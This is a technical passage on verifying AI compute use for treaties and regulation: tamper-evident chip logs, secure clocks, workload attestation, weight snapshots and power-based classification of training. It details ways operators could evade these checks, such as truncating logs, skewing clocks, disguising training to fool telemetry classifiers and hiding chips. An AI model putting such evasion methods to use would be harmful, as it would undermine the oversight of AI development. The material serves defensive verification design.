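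### How much storage a log needs

A record of 200 bytes has room for the features described so far. One possible layout is:

| Field | Bytes |
|---|---|
| Sequence number | 4 |
| Running totals for five groups of number formats | 40 |
| Firmware hash | 32 |
| Hash of previous record | 32 |
| Authentication code | 32 |
| Secret random number | 16 |
| Time | 8 |
| Event type and data, such as the hash of a signed report | 36 |

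Hourly records for five years then need

24 × 365 × 5 × 200 = 8.76 million bytes

or about 9 megabytes per chip. Ten extra event records a day would raise this to 12 megabytes. The hourly logs of all 50,000 chips would take about 440 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive.

Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a detailed log of the chip's instructions, describing each kernel (a small program that the chip runs), would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second per chip. Over five years that comes to 1.6 terabytes, 180,000 times as much as a log of hourly totals.

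Only the latest hash, the record count and the totals need protected memory, and together they take less than 100 bytes. Petrie and Aarne recommend a similar division, with months of logs in ordinary storage and a small secure memory to detect changes. The operator could still destroy the logs in ordinary storage, so an accounting rule has to treat missing records as a violation unless the operator can supply a backup.

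### Carrying log hashes in location replies

The verifier can detect truncation from a hash only if it receives the hash before the operator shortens the log. Location checks already involve a regular exchange of signed messages. O'Gara and colleagues describe signed ping replies and signed compute measurements as separate mechanisms, but one exchange could serve both purposes. The chip would sign its latest log hash, record count and running total along with the server's random message.

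If the chip pings daily, the operator could remove at most the last day's records without contradicting a hash the verifier already held. At 40% utilisation, a day's work is 3.5 × 10^19 operations, or 1.7% of the chip's share of the 10^26 run. The ping dates also give approximate dates for the records between them, even if the chip has no secure clock.

The additional data must not delay the reply, because the verifier would count the delay as distance. Sending 100 more bytes over a one-gigabit connection takes 0.8 microseconds and adds only 80 metres to the calculated distance. But writing a new record to flash before replying might take 10 milliseconds, which would add 1,000 km. The chip can avoid this by answering twice. The server times the first reply, which is a quick signature on the random message. The second reply signs the same message together with the log data, and can take as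 long as necessary.

A location rule that might later support accounting should leave room in the reply format for:

- a version number, so that servers can distinguish old replies from new ones
- a hash of up to 64 bytes, in case a longer hash function becomes standard
- the record count and several running totals
- a field of variable length for later additions, such as the top hash of a tree
- a much longer signature.

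The signature takes up the most space. Petrie and Aarne recommend signatures that quantum computers can't break. ML-DSA, a US standard for such signatures, produces signatures of 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature. An internet packet usually carries no more than about 1,500 bytes, so the format must allow a reply to span several packets.

Chips without meters can leave the accounting fields empty, and servers that check only location can ignore them. Reserving the fields now takes almost no extra work, whereas adding them later could require new firmware on every chip and new software on every landmark server.

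The running total shows how heavily the operator uses the chip, which an export authority doesn't need to know. Until an accounting rule applies, the chip could send only the hash and the record count. That would prevent the operator from rewriting its usage history later, but wouldn't disclose that history yet.

### Chips that are offline

A chip loses contact when the operator switches it off, ships it, sends it for repair or installs it in a data centre with no internet connection. O'Gara and colleagues list such isolated data centres as an open problem for location checks. Accounting has more options because it can tolerate delay. Schneier and Kelsey describe a version of their protocol in which couriers carry the messages on diskettes, and another in which people read a shortened hash over the telephone. An inspector could bring random numbers to an isolated data centre and leave with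 the signed hashes. At 250 bytes each, the replies from 50,000 chips would take up 12.5 megabytes.

The chip keeps adding to its log while it is offline. When the chip reconnects after six weeks, the verifier requests every record since the last hash it holds and checks that the hash chain continues from there. A chip that was powered off will have a restart record and an unchanged total, while one that worked throughout will have about 1,000 new records and a higher total.

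If the chip never returns, the rule could be to count it as having run at peak speed since its last contact. Over six weeks, that would be 3.6 × 10^21 operations, nearly twice the chip's share of the 10^26 run. This would give operators a strong reason to hand over broken chips for inspection.

Chips can also record one another's hashes. Schneier and Kelsey designed such cross-links for electronic wallets, so that a bank could trace a wallet whose protection had failed. If the chips in a training cluster exchanged hashes daily and the operator left 8,400 of them out of its report, the logs of the other chips would reveal the omission because they would contain hashes from the missing ones. The firmware would have to enforce the exchange between all chips that work together, because otherwise the operator could exclude the unreported chips.

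For secret facilities, Petrie and Aarne suggest either keeping logs on site, like an aircraft's black box, for inspectors to open only after an incident, or releasing them after a set delay. Both options protect recent work from competitors but, like infrequent inspections, may reveal a violation too late to stop the run.

### Certificates that an operator might hide

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) considers chips that issue a signed certificate for each job. An operator could hand over certificates for permitted jobs and hide the rest. The paper proposes four ways to detect or discourage this, which a verifier can combine.

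| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | The chip stores its certificates, or a count of them, and signs this information with the verifier's random number | The storage must resist rollback and never overflow |
| Continuous power | Certificates stay in memory, and the chip proves that it has not restarted, for example by returning a password it received at start-up | A repair or power cut ends the proof |
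| Compute accounting | Each certificate gives the computation it covers, and the sum must match a known total | The operator may claim work that it did not do |
| Offline licensing | The chip limits its own functions unless it receives confirmation that its certificates arrived | The operator must accept outside control over the chip |

The simplest tamper-evident usage log is a stored count of the certificates a chip has issued. If the chip has issued 57 and the operator produces 55, two are missing. As Baker and colleagues note, the count should include certificates still in preparation. Otherwise, the operator could keep a certificate out of the count by cutting the power just before the chip finished it. But a count doesn't show how large the missing jobs were.

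Compute accounting can show how much chip time is unexplained. The example cluster uses about 83 million chip-hours in its 69-day run. If the operator produces certificates for only 69 million, it has to explain the other 14 million. It might say the chips were idle, or falsely claim to have run the same harmless job several times. Baker and colleagues would check for near-duplicate jobs to catch this. They also warn that a measure based on clock time needs protection against overclocking, which means running a chip faster than its rated speed.

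A usage log can record both the number of jobs and how much computation each one used. The chip would write one record when a job starts and another when it ends, each with a running total of computation. The difference between the two totals would be the amount the job used. The end record would also contain the hash of the job's certificate, so if someone hid the certificate, the log would still contain a hash with no matching document.

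## Secure clocks

A location check needs no clock on the chip, because the landmark server does the timing. Compute accounting needs dates for some purposes, but the server can supply most of them if the chip stays in contact. A secure clock on the chip matters mainly when the chip runs for weeks without contacting the server, or when a permission has to expire on a fixed date.

### What accounting uses time for

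A lifetime total needs no dates, but the verifier has to assign operations to a period when a rule limits computation per year or takes effect on a certain day. The verifier can also use elapsed time to check whether a count is physically possible, since no chip can exceed its peak speed. Enforcing a limit on cluster size depends on knowing which chips worked at the same time, and a regulator that licenses chips may want a licence to expire on a set date.

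Time can also be part of the unit of compute. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats compute as a number of chips running for some time. Under that approach, an operator mainly argues that the remaining unverified operations or chip-hours are too few for a violation. The clock can still be outside the chip. Baker and colleagues describe counting active chip-hours with external sensors, and the verifier can keep the time for those sensors.

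### Dating a count with two signed replies

Suppose the chip signs its running total whenever it answers a ping. The server sends its first random message at time s₁ and receives the reply to its second message at time r₂. The chip can't have signed the first total before s₁, because the message did not yet exist, and it can't have signed the second total after r₂. All the work counted between the totals C₁ and C₂ therefore took place between those two times, and

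C₂ − C₁ ≤ P × (r₂ − s₁)

where P is the chip's peak speed. For the example chip, the limit for one day is 8.64 × 10^19 operations. If the total grew by 9.5 × 10^19 in a day, the operator may have overclocked the chip, the meter may be faulty, or two chips may be using the same device key. P has to be the peak for the fastest number format, so a chip that runs twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic has twice the limit. This test can't expose a count that is too low, so it doesn't replace a secure meter.

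If a treaty takes effect at midnight and the chips answer pings at noon, the verifier can't tell how much of the work between the two pings came before midnight. For the example cluster at 40% utilisation, that work amounts to 1.7 × 10^24 operations, or 1.7% of a 10^26 limit. The verifier can avoid most of this uncertainty by pinging all 50,000 chips around midnight. If they all answer within five minutes, the uncertainty is at most 1.5 × 10^22 operations, or 0.015% of the limit. An operator might disconnect its chips at midnight to hide how much work came before the treaty took effect. The rule can remove this incentive by assigning all the work between the surrounding replies to the period with the stricter limit.

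Regular pings can also be more frequent. If each chip is pinged once an hour, the whole cluster sends about 14 replies a second, which a single server can handle. Each chip can then perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations between pings, less than 0.2% of its share of the 10^26-operation run.

Rival states might disagree about when a reply arrived. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) addresses this problem with a device that hashes all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The device sends the hashes to the verifier through an optical splitter, which gives the operator an identical copy. Both sides record the arrival time at practically the same moment, so neither has to trust a clock inside the device. An operator could keep its own timed copies of ping messages in the same way.

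### Where signed replies are not enough

If a chip is offline for six weeks, its replies to the location checks before and after show how much work it did but not when. If a treaty took effect in the third week, the operator could claim that the chip did all the work before then. The usage log gives the order of the records but no reliable dates. Even "hourly" records prove little without a secure clock, because an operator who slows the chip's oscillator also makes each recorded hour longer. The designer can at least make the records regular by having the chip write one after each fixed amount of work.

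Data centres without a network connection have this problem permanently. If an inspector collects signed totals every 90 days, the limit between visits is 7.8 × 10^21 operations per chip, almost four times its share of the 10^26 run. A one-way link could bring in a fresh random value each day without letting any data out. Log records that follow the value can't be older than it. But the operator could hold the value back for a week before passing it to the chip, so the link establishes only the earliest possible date for those records. Establishing their latest possible date requires sending a hash out of the site.

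Daily replies also can't show whether two chips that each worked for 12 hours did so at the same time or one after the other. The total for a training run is the same either way, but the timing matters for a limit on cluster size, or if the verifier wants to compare a chip's log with the building's electricity use minute by minute. If only the order of events matters, chips can store one another's log hashes, since a record must exist before another chip can store its hash.

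### Permissions that expire

Petrie's 2024 licensing design measures licences in clock cycles instead of dates. The example licence allows 10^15 cycles, or about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. Every AI chip can count its own cycles. The owner of an isolated data centre can request licences by email.

An operator could stockpile licences and, with a year's supply, keep running its chips for a year after the regulator stopped issuing new ones. Petrie suggests that regulators ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock, so that each licence can have an activation deadline. The security blocks described earlier prevent stockpiling without a clock, because each licence has to match a random number that the chip has just generated, but the blocks need a response from the authority at every renewal.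 An on-chip clock is therefore most useful for licences that must expire on time at isolated sites.

### How a secure clock works

Most real-time clocks count the vibrations of a quartz crystal, commonly 32,768 per second. An ordinary crystal might be wrong by 20 parts per million, which is 1.7 seconds a day or about ten minutes a year. In ten minutes the example chip performs at most 6 × 10^17 operations, or 0.03% of its share of the run. That precision is good enough, and the difficulty is stopping the operator from changing the clock's rate.

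Heating a clock is one way to change its rate. Warming a simple crystal from 25 to 85 °C slows it by roughly 120 parts per million, or ten seconds a day. O'Gara and colleagues propose continuously correcting the rate for temperature and pressure, using sensors that can trigger a protective response, such as erasing keys, if their readings look abnormal.

Replacing the crystal with a signal generator is a more powerful attack, because the operator can then run the clock at half speed or stop it. The chip can detect this by comparing the crystal with a second oscillator built from transistors on the die. It may be wrong by several per cent, but it is hard to reach, and a sudden change in the ratio between the two suggests tampering. Petrie notes that AI chips probably already have several clocks that could check one another. The verifier can also compare the chip's clock with its own at every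 ping. This exposes a clock that is always slow, but the operator can evade it by slowing the clock after one ping and speeding it up before the next.

### The TPM's clock

The TPM, the security chip on many server boards, includes the most widely used clock of this general kind. The standard from the Trusted Computing Group (TCG) defines two values. "Time" counts milliseconds since the timing circuit last received power. "Clock" carries on from a saved value after a power cut, and software can move it forward but not back, unless someone clears the TPM for a new owner. The manual page for Arch Linux's *tpm2_gettime*, a command that requests a signed time report, gives this sample:

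| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 13,673,142 | Milliseconds since the last start, about 3.8 hours |
| Clock | 13,673,142 | Milliseconds of powered time, plus any forward adjustment |
| Reset count | 0 | Full resets since someone last cleared the TPM |
| Restart count | 0 | Lesser interruptions since the last reset |
| Safe | Yes | The TPM has never reported a later Clock value |

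To limit memory wear, the TPM may wait up to 2^22 milliseconds, about 70 minutes, between saves of Clock. If the power fails just before a save, Clock can restart more than an hour behind, and the TPM reports it as unsafe until the next save. Unlike TPM counters, Clock does not jump ahead after a power failure, because each jump would push it further into the future and nobody could set it back.

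An operator can exploit this gap by repeatedly running the machine for less than 70 minutes and cutting the power without an orderly shutdown, so that Clock keeps returning to the same hour. Hiding the 58-day run this way would take about 1,200 restarts, which would show up in the reset count.

Changing the clock's rate is easier. TCG allows the hardware to be wrong by 15% and lets anyone with the owner's password adjust the rate by another 15% in software. The operator is the owner, so it could make the clock run up to 32.5% fast or slow, an error of up to 19 days over the 58-day run. TCG warns that Clock is no replacement for other time sources and recommends having an outside service countersign its values occasionally. A verifier can then estimate the dates in between, much as it does with signed ping replies.

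### Trusted time inside protected processors

Trusted execution environments have a similar weakness, because their time source is usually outside the protected area. Intel's SGX once had a trusted-time function, but *COoL-TEE* (2025) reports that it has been unavailable since 2020. Programs can read the processor's timestamp counter, which ticks at a fixed rate, but the operating system can change the counter whenever it interrupts the program.

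Processors based on the open RISC-V design have the same problem. According to *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026), any firmware running at the highest privilege level can overwrite the register that counts ticks since the last restart. This could affect AI chips, since Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 RISC-V control cores.

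Researchers have tried to restore trusted time by having machines check one another's clocks. In a protocol called Triad, a protected program that has been interrupted requests the time from its peers on other machines and adopts the highest value. Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and Simonet-Boulogne (2025), in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol*, found that one compromised machine with a fast clock could push the clocks of honest machines arbitrarily far ahead, and that those machines then spread the error to others.

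*TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement protocol that uses the other machines only for checks and never copies their time. Each program synchronises with an outside time server. After every interruption, and at least every 1.5 seconds, it must also confirm that its clock agrees with enough of its peers. Both protocols were tested with one of three machines compromised. Under Triad, the attacker slowed its own machine's clock by 93 milliseconds per second, which would amount to more than five days over the 58-day run. Under TriHaRd, the error stayed within 130 microseconds, but the attacked clock was available only 60% of the time.

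TriHaRd is a large improvement for a cloud service, but it depends on an honest majority. It tolerates f compromised machines in a group of 2f + 1, but in compute accounting one operator controls the whole group. Newer Intel and AMD features protect the timestamp counter of a whole virtual machine without relying on peers, but they require trusting more code. These protections cover the server's main processor, so a meter inside the GPU would still need its own clock.

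### Batteries in shipping, use and repair

A clock needs a battery to keep calendar time while the chip is off. But a chip that is off performs no operations, so accounting requires the right time only while the chip is running. A connected chip can request a signed time from the verifier at every start. If the operator delays the reply by ten seconds, the clock is at most ten seconds slow, which could misdate only 10^16 operations.

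A clock without a battery is useful even at an isolated site, provided that the log records restarts. Suppose a chip spends six weeks out of contact and its clock counts four weeks of running time, which means the chip was off for two weeks. If the log contains one restart, the chip was off for the full two weeks just before it, and the verifier can date every record. If the log contains two restarts, the operator could have divided the two weeks between them in any way, so the dates of records between the restarts are uncertain by up to two weeks. A battery would remove this uncertainty by keeping the clock running while the chip is off.

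The battery itself can be small. A clock circuit draws about one microampere, and a common coin cell holds 220 milliampere-hours:

220,000 microampere-hours ÷ 1 microampere = 220,000 hours, or 25 years

Ageing and heat shorten the cell's life, but O'Gara and colleagues assume an AI chip's working life is only about three years. Active tamper detection needs much more power. A mesh monitor drawing 50 microamperes would empty the same cell in six months.

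Repairs are harder. If the battery is inside a sealed enclosure, a technician can't replace it without breaking the seal, and if it is outside, the operator can disconnect it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a large battery outside and a small one inside, so that removing the outer battery would trigger a response only after a delay long enough for maintenance. If 1% of batteries failed each year, the example cluster would have 500 failures a year. After a failure, a connected chip with a plain clock could request the time again, but a chip with tamper response would have to treat the loss of power as a possible attack. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) even suggests a circuit that destroys the chip when its power runs out, so a flat battery could cost the owner $30,000.

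Active tamper detection is also harder to ship than a clock alone. It has to run throughout the journey, which O'Gara and colleagues compare to refrigerated transport, whereas a clock could stop on the way and be set on arrival. Lithium batteries sent by air are subject to dangerous-goods rules, although the rules for coin cells installed in equipment are fairly light.

### Whether to leave the clock out

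Whether a clock is worth including depends largely on the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne list accurate timekeeping as a design goal and want a reliable real-time clock for time-dependent rules. They also consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying past use, and such an enclosure probably needs no battery. If the designers choose active tamper response instead, the device will already have a battery, so a clock will add almost nothing to the cost.

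The secure clock is the easiest part to leave out of the hardware that accounting needs beyond a location check, because a verifier can add one later without opening the chips. At an isolated site, a sealed box with its own clock and battery could ping all 50,000 chips every hour and store their signed totals for the next inspector. If an operator unplugged the box, the record would have a gap with known start and end times. This approach works only if the chips can already sign a protected total and a count of their restarts. The exception is when a government expects to issue licences with expiry dates to isolated sites. An outside box can record that a licence has expired, but a chip that must stop by itself on that date needs its own secure clock and battery from the start.

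## Workload attestation and totals for a whole training run

A protected count can show that a chip performed 2 × 10^21 operations in two months, but not whether the chip was training a model or answering customers' questions, or which other chips worked on the same job. A limit on training runs applies to a whole job, so the verifier needs evidence about what the work was and about every chip that took part.

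O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence, which place different demands on the hardware:

| Level | Example of a finding | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of compute | These chips performed 10^26 operations | Secure meters |
| Class of work | These chips were training a model | Patterns in power, memory and network use |
| Details of the work | This program and dataset produced this model | Code, data and saved copies of the model |

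A cap on the total computation done by a country's chips would require measuring only the amount. A rule that restricts training but allows inference (running a finished model) also requires knowing which kind of work the chips did. A threshold for each model, like the one in the EU's AI Act, requires enough detail to assign operations to the right model.

### What current attestation reports omit

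An attestation report from an Nvidia GPU covers the chip's identity, its firmware, and settings such as whether confidential computing is on. Two H100s with the same firmware and settings produce matching measurements even if one is training a model and the other is serving customers. The report contains no fingerprint of the program, the model or the data, no operation count, and no list of the other GPUs on the job.

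With confidential computing, the server's main processor can sign a measurement of the virtual machine that controls the GPU. This narrows down which software is running, but the same training program can run for an hour or for two months, and the operator can load the data and settings after the measurement.

### Binding a job to its count

Workload attestation would supply the missing information in a signed certificate for each job. If a chip had a secure meter, a proposal by Baker and colleagues could work as follows:

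1. The operator loads the job with a declaration in a fixed format. It states whether the job is training or inference, and where in memory the data and the weights will be. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and together they make up the model.
2. The chip's system software hashes the declaration, the program and the starting weights. This hash becomes the job's identity.
3. The root of trust records the job's identity and the meter reading at the start.
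4. During the job, the system software compares the movement of data with the declaration. In training, for example, the chips regularly combine their results to update the weights.
5. At the end, the root of trust signs a certificate containing the job's identity, both meter readings, a hash of the final weights and the identities of the chips that took part.

The certificate must include the starting weights because developers often continue from an earlier model. If one job uses 8 × 10^25 operations and a later job adds 3 × 10^25, neither reaches 10^26, but training the final model took 1.1 × 10^26. The verifier can connect the two jobs by matching the final weights of one to the starting weights of the other. An operator could break this match by changing a single weight between jobs, so the rule should require each job to start either from random weights that the operator didn't choose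 or from weights in an earlier certificate.

A hash stops the operator from changing the declaration later, but the original declaration could still be false. The comparison in step 4 is the hardest part, because an operator could disguise the real weights as ordinary data or output. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Developers have released a limited open-source version of such certificates, but nobody has shown that chips can issue them reliably for a large training run whose operator is trying to cheat.

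### Weight snapshots and partial re-runs

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to test declarations after the work is over. At random moments, the chip's firmware briefly halts the job, copies the weights in the chip's memory to the operator's storage and keeps a hash of them. The moments have to be random because the operator could otherwise load harmless weights just before each snapshot. The operator also keeps a training transcript of the data, the settings and the checkpoints, which are intermediate copies of the whole model. An inspector later reads the hashes from a sample of chips and asks for the transcript of the training run that produced each one.

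Snapshots are useful evidence because the weights result from a very long calculation. It is probably very hard to invent a different but plausible training history that ends in the same weights.

The number of chips to inspect depends on q, the share of chips in the secret run, f, the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and T, the number of days between inspections. If the run lasts as long as that interval, Shavit's formula reduces to

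n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−f × T)))

where p is the desired chance of finding at least one relevant snapshot. Shavit's examples use one snapshot per chip every ten days, monthly inspections and a 90% chance of detection. At those settings, an inspector could detect a secret run on 5,000 of the example cluster's 50,000 chips by examining 24 chips a month. A snapshot from before the run passed the legal limit proves no violation, so Shavit guarantees this rate only for runs of at least twice the limit. A verifier who wants to catch smaller violations can set its own threshold lower.

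The snapshots also slow training, because chips in a large run have to wait for one another. At Shavit's rate, 50,000 chips would take 5,000 snapshots a day, or one every 17 seconds. If each snapshot stopped the cluster for a second, the run would lose about 6% of its time. With one snapshot per chip every 100 days, the loss would fall to 0.6%, but the inspector would need to examine 88 chips a month instead of 24. The lower rate is better for a large cluster, since 64 more inspections a month cost far less than 5% of its output.

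For a worldwide scheme, Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Finding runs of about 10^25 FLOP would then take some 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, the work would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

The verifier tests a transcript by picking random pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeating the training between them and comparing the results. Shavit adapted this step from proof-of-learning, a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues for showing that someone had trained a model. Repeating 1% of a 10^26-operation run would take 1,000 of the example chips about 29 days, and 0.1% would take about three days. Those chips must be in a data centre that both sides trust, because the verifier needs to be able to rely on the results and the developer needs to keep its model secret.

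Repeating a computation seldom gives exactly the same results, because small differences in hardware and in the order of additions change the rounding. The verifier has to allow some error, which a cheater could exploit. Baker and colleagues report that in some experiments this random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

Random re-runs can also miss a false join between two genuine pieces of training. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and only one is false, a verifier who re-runs ten at random has a 1% chance of finding it. Later in 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed tests that take less compute and that a verifier can apply to every checkpoint. Models tend to memorise the data they have just seen, so one test checks whether a checkpoint does unusually well on the most recent data in its transcript. They also proposed randomising the starting weights and the data order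 so that an operator cannot choose either to produce a desired result.

Baker and colleagues also describe attacks that use the program itself. A supposed training program could copy finished weights out of its "data" instead of calculating them. They suggest checking that the code has the normal structure of training, but warn that all these tests rely on rules of thumb and that researchers have tried them only in limited experiments.

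Re-runs help with accounting as well as with identifying the model. The verifier can measure the operations in a few segments, multiply by the number of segments in the transcript, and compare the result with the total on the certificate. If the estimate is 8 × 10^25 operations and the certificate total is 10^26, the operator has to explain the other 2 × 10^25. Recomputation might account for the difference, or the operator might have padded the declared job to hide another one.

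### Classifying work from power and other readings

A verifier without access to the code or weights may still be able to recognise training by its physical effects. The best-known accuracy figure for this approach, 95%, comes from experiments on a different task. In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published readings from 3,430 AI jobs on Nvidia V100 GPUs at a university computing centre. The jobs used ten kinds of neural network, which the researchers divided into 26 classes. Their best random forest (a vote among many decision trees) picked the right class 93% of the time from one minute of power, temperature, memory and utilisation readings.

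Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) exceeded 95% accuracy in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* by summarising each job's whole history. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) cited that result in *Governing Through the Cloud* as evidence that cloud companies could classify work, but warned that it might not hold for the largest AI jobs. Ansari later described it as 95% accuracy in identifying AI training, which overstates the result because the classifiers distinguished one neural network from another and were not tested on disguised jobs.

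Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested the more relevant question of whether a GPU is training. They ran 162 programs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, and recorded nine standard readings once a second. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of training and mislabelled about 3% of other work as training. At that 3% rate, if a cluster of 50,000 chips ran only inference, about 1,500 of them would be mislabelled at any moment. Longer observation may not remove these errors, because a job that resembles training may keep resembling it.

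Rahman and Tajdari then designed disguises and retrained the classifier over five rounds. Before retraining, even simple changes in the GPU's activity could reduce detection to 6%. After retraining, the classifier caught every kind of disguise it had been trained on. Regulators should care more about new disguises. The classifier detected 95% of these on average when their designer had no access to it, but only 43% to 87% when the designer knew how an earlier version worked. One such disguise ran a copy of the classifier beside the training job and switched to other work whenever the copy rated the activity as more likely to be training.

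The classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training that ran across several GPUs, because traffic between chips provides extra clues. The largest machine tested had only eight GPUs, so this is encouraging but indirect evidence about large clusters. The result also depends on untampered counter readings, which today come from software that the operator controls. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for a protected path to the counters, signed readings and secure boot for the monitoring program.

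A probe outside the chip can measure its activity without relying on the operator's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one H200 and took five-second recordings at 10 million readings a second. They recorded 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. Training stood out mainly because the chip's power drops briefly during the optimiser update, the step that changes the weights. The drop occurs because memory speed limits this step.

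They also tried four ways to disguise training. The table gives the share of disguised training that the detector caught, as a range across models. The "hardened" detector had been trained on the other three disguises but not on the one being tested.

| Disguise | Detector trained on ordinary work | Hardened detector |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting the optimiser update into pieces | 100% | 100% |
| Slowing the chip down | 74–92% | 100% |
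| Mixing training with decoy inference | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing decoy inference with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to a model | 30–74% | 48–88% |

An extra rule that checked for the drop in power raised the hardened detector's detection rate on LoRA to at least 98%. The disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%, which would lengthen the example cluster's 58-day run to between 81 and 189 days. LoRA is also a poor substitute for training a large model from scratch, because it changes only a small fraction of the weights.

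These results come from a single GPU, and every training recording contained at least one complete optimiser update. Updates in a large run may be further apart than five seconds, so a verifier would need longer recordings. It would also need to install probes inside the operator's data centre and protect them from tampering.

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) looked for signals that remain useful when neither the host computer nor the GPU can be trusted. They found that changes in response times and memory delays reveal patterns of use. These changes could expose a busy chip that is claimed to be idle, but they don't show how many operations it performed.

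Classification is best used to choose which jobs to inspect more closely. A secure meter still counts the operations if an operator disguises training as inference.

### Attesting many chips as one cluster

A training run needs a certificate for the whole group of chips. O'Gara and colleagues note that the H100 has circuits to encrypt traffic between one GPU and its host, but that protecting several GPUs together would probably require encrypting the NVLink connections too. The newer chips described earlier have that encryption, and Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks extend confidential computing across 72 GPUs. The example cluster would fill about 700 such racks, so a verifier would still have to combine hundreds of groups and confirm which ones worked on the same run.

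Baker and colleagues suggest that chips check one another before they share work. Each chip would present a signed certificate showing that it runs the required logging software, and a main processor would include every chip's identity in the job's certificate. Without this check, an operator could mix reporting chips with chips that keep no records. Petrie and Aarne also want their guarantee processors to authenticate each other, so they can enforce a rule on a job that spans many chips.

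Checking membership once is not enough, because the operator could swap chips after the job starts. Encrypting the traffic would solve this, provided that only listed chips held the keys. Occasional random challenges would be simpler but less secure.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to limit membership. In a fixed set, the manufacturer permanently joins a group of chips and restricts their connections to anything outside. With an adjustable cap, each chip accepts a limited number of partners, and only a trusted authority can change the number. The adjustable cap is more practical for large clusters, where technicians regularly replace failed parts. If the goal is only to count chips, they could list their partners without limiting them, which would give the authority no power over cluster size.

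Both designs are weak at the boundary between groups. In a common form of training, each group works on different data and then sends the others only its averaged corrections to the weights. An operator who compromises a few chips can use them to pass these corrections between groups while all the other chips report accurately. The certificates would then show two small runs instead of one large one. Data could also travel through the host processors, though more slowly.

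### Adding up a run

Once the verifier knows which chips took part, the total for the run is

F = Σ (E_i − B_i), summed over every chip i in the run

where B_i is chip i's meter reading when it joined the job and E_i is the reading when it left. If all 50,000 chips increase their readings by 2 × 10^21, F is 10^26. A replacement chip gets its own entry, and the chip it replaced keeps the operations it had already performed. At the fault rate mentioned earlier, the 58-day run would have about 700 GPU faults, so the list could be several hundred chips longer than the cluster is at any one time.

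The sum is too low if chips are missing from it. If the operator leaves out 5,000 of the 50,000 chips, the verifier misses a tenth of the cluster's capacity, and a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations appears as 9.9 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 limit. The operator could also use the missing chips for a separate run. At 40% utilisation, they would pass the European threshold of 10^25 operations in 58 days and reach 10^26 in about 19 months.

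If the chip register lists all 50,000 chips, the verifier sees at once that 5,000 have not reported. If the operator obtained the 5,000 secretly, they will be missing from the register, and inspectors who choose chips from it will never choose one of them. Shavit therefore proposes tracking each chip from the factory and checking serial numbers during inspections, which also reveals whether an owner has secretly resold a chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also prefers tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because chips come from a few factories.

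Metering a building's electricity supply provides a separate check. At 700 watts each, 45,000 chips draw 31.5 megawatts and 50,000 draw 35. If an operator hid 5,000 of its 50,000 chips, the meter could reveal the extra 3.5 megawatts, unless the hidden chips were elsewhere. Older chips, and any others outside the scope of a location law, would still be missing from the register, so a verifier could not reliably detect runs small enough to fit within their combined capacity.

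Double counting makes the sum too high. It can happen by accident if a server reports a total for its eight GPUs and the GPUs also report separately. An operator can also do it deliberately, using the same 10^26 operations to account for two declared jobs so that it can hide another 10^26 operations. Certificates with meter readings prevent this because each operation falls between one pair of readings on one chip, so the verifier only has to reject certificates whose ranges overlap on the same chip. If two jobs share a chip at the same time, the chip needs a separate count for each.

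The third error is to count one run spread across several sites as several smaller runs. The records then include every operation, but no single total shows the size of the whole run.

### Accounting for every chip's time

A verifier can also check whether the amount of unexplained work is large enough for a violation. For this purpose, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that data centres keep a registry of their chips' activities and prove that the entries are true.

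The example cluster provides 438 million chip-hours a year. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs at least 28 million of them at peak 16-bit speed, so an operator without secure meters has to account for about 94% of its chip time. With secure meters, the verifier knows that the chips performed 6.3 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, so the operator has to account for only 84% of those operations and can keep more of its work private.

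Baker and colleagues examine how to do this for chips without trustworthy meters. The verifier could assume that each declared job ran as efficiently as possible. If a job should have taken 40 million chip-hours but the operator claims 69 million, 29 million remain unexplained. This assumption disadvantages an honest company with inefficient software, and the verifier needs a good estimate of the best possible efficiency. Utilisation can range from under 1% to about 90%, depending on the work and the hardware.

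The verifier could instead estimate operations from power readings, but one reading may fit several kinds of work. In an example from Baker and colleagues, one server could have done 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, while another could have done 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator claims 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second, but actually did 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, which hides half of its work. The verifier can prevent this by accepting only efficient combinations of jobs. Counting each job separately on each chip also avoids the problem.

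### One run across several sites

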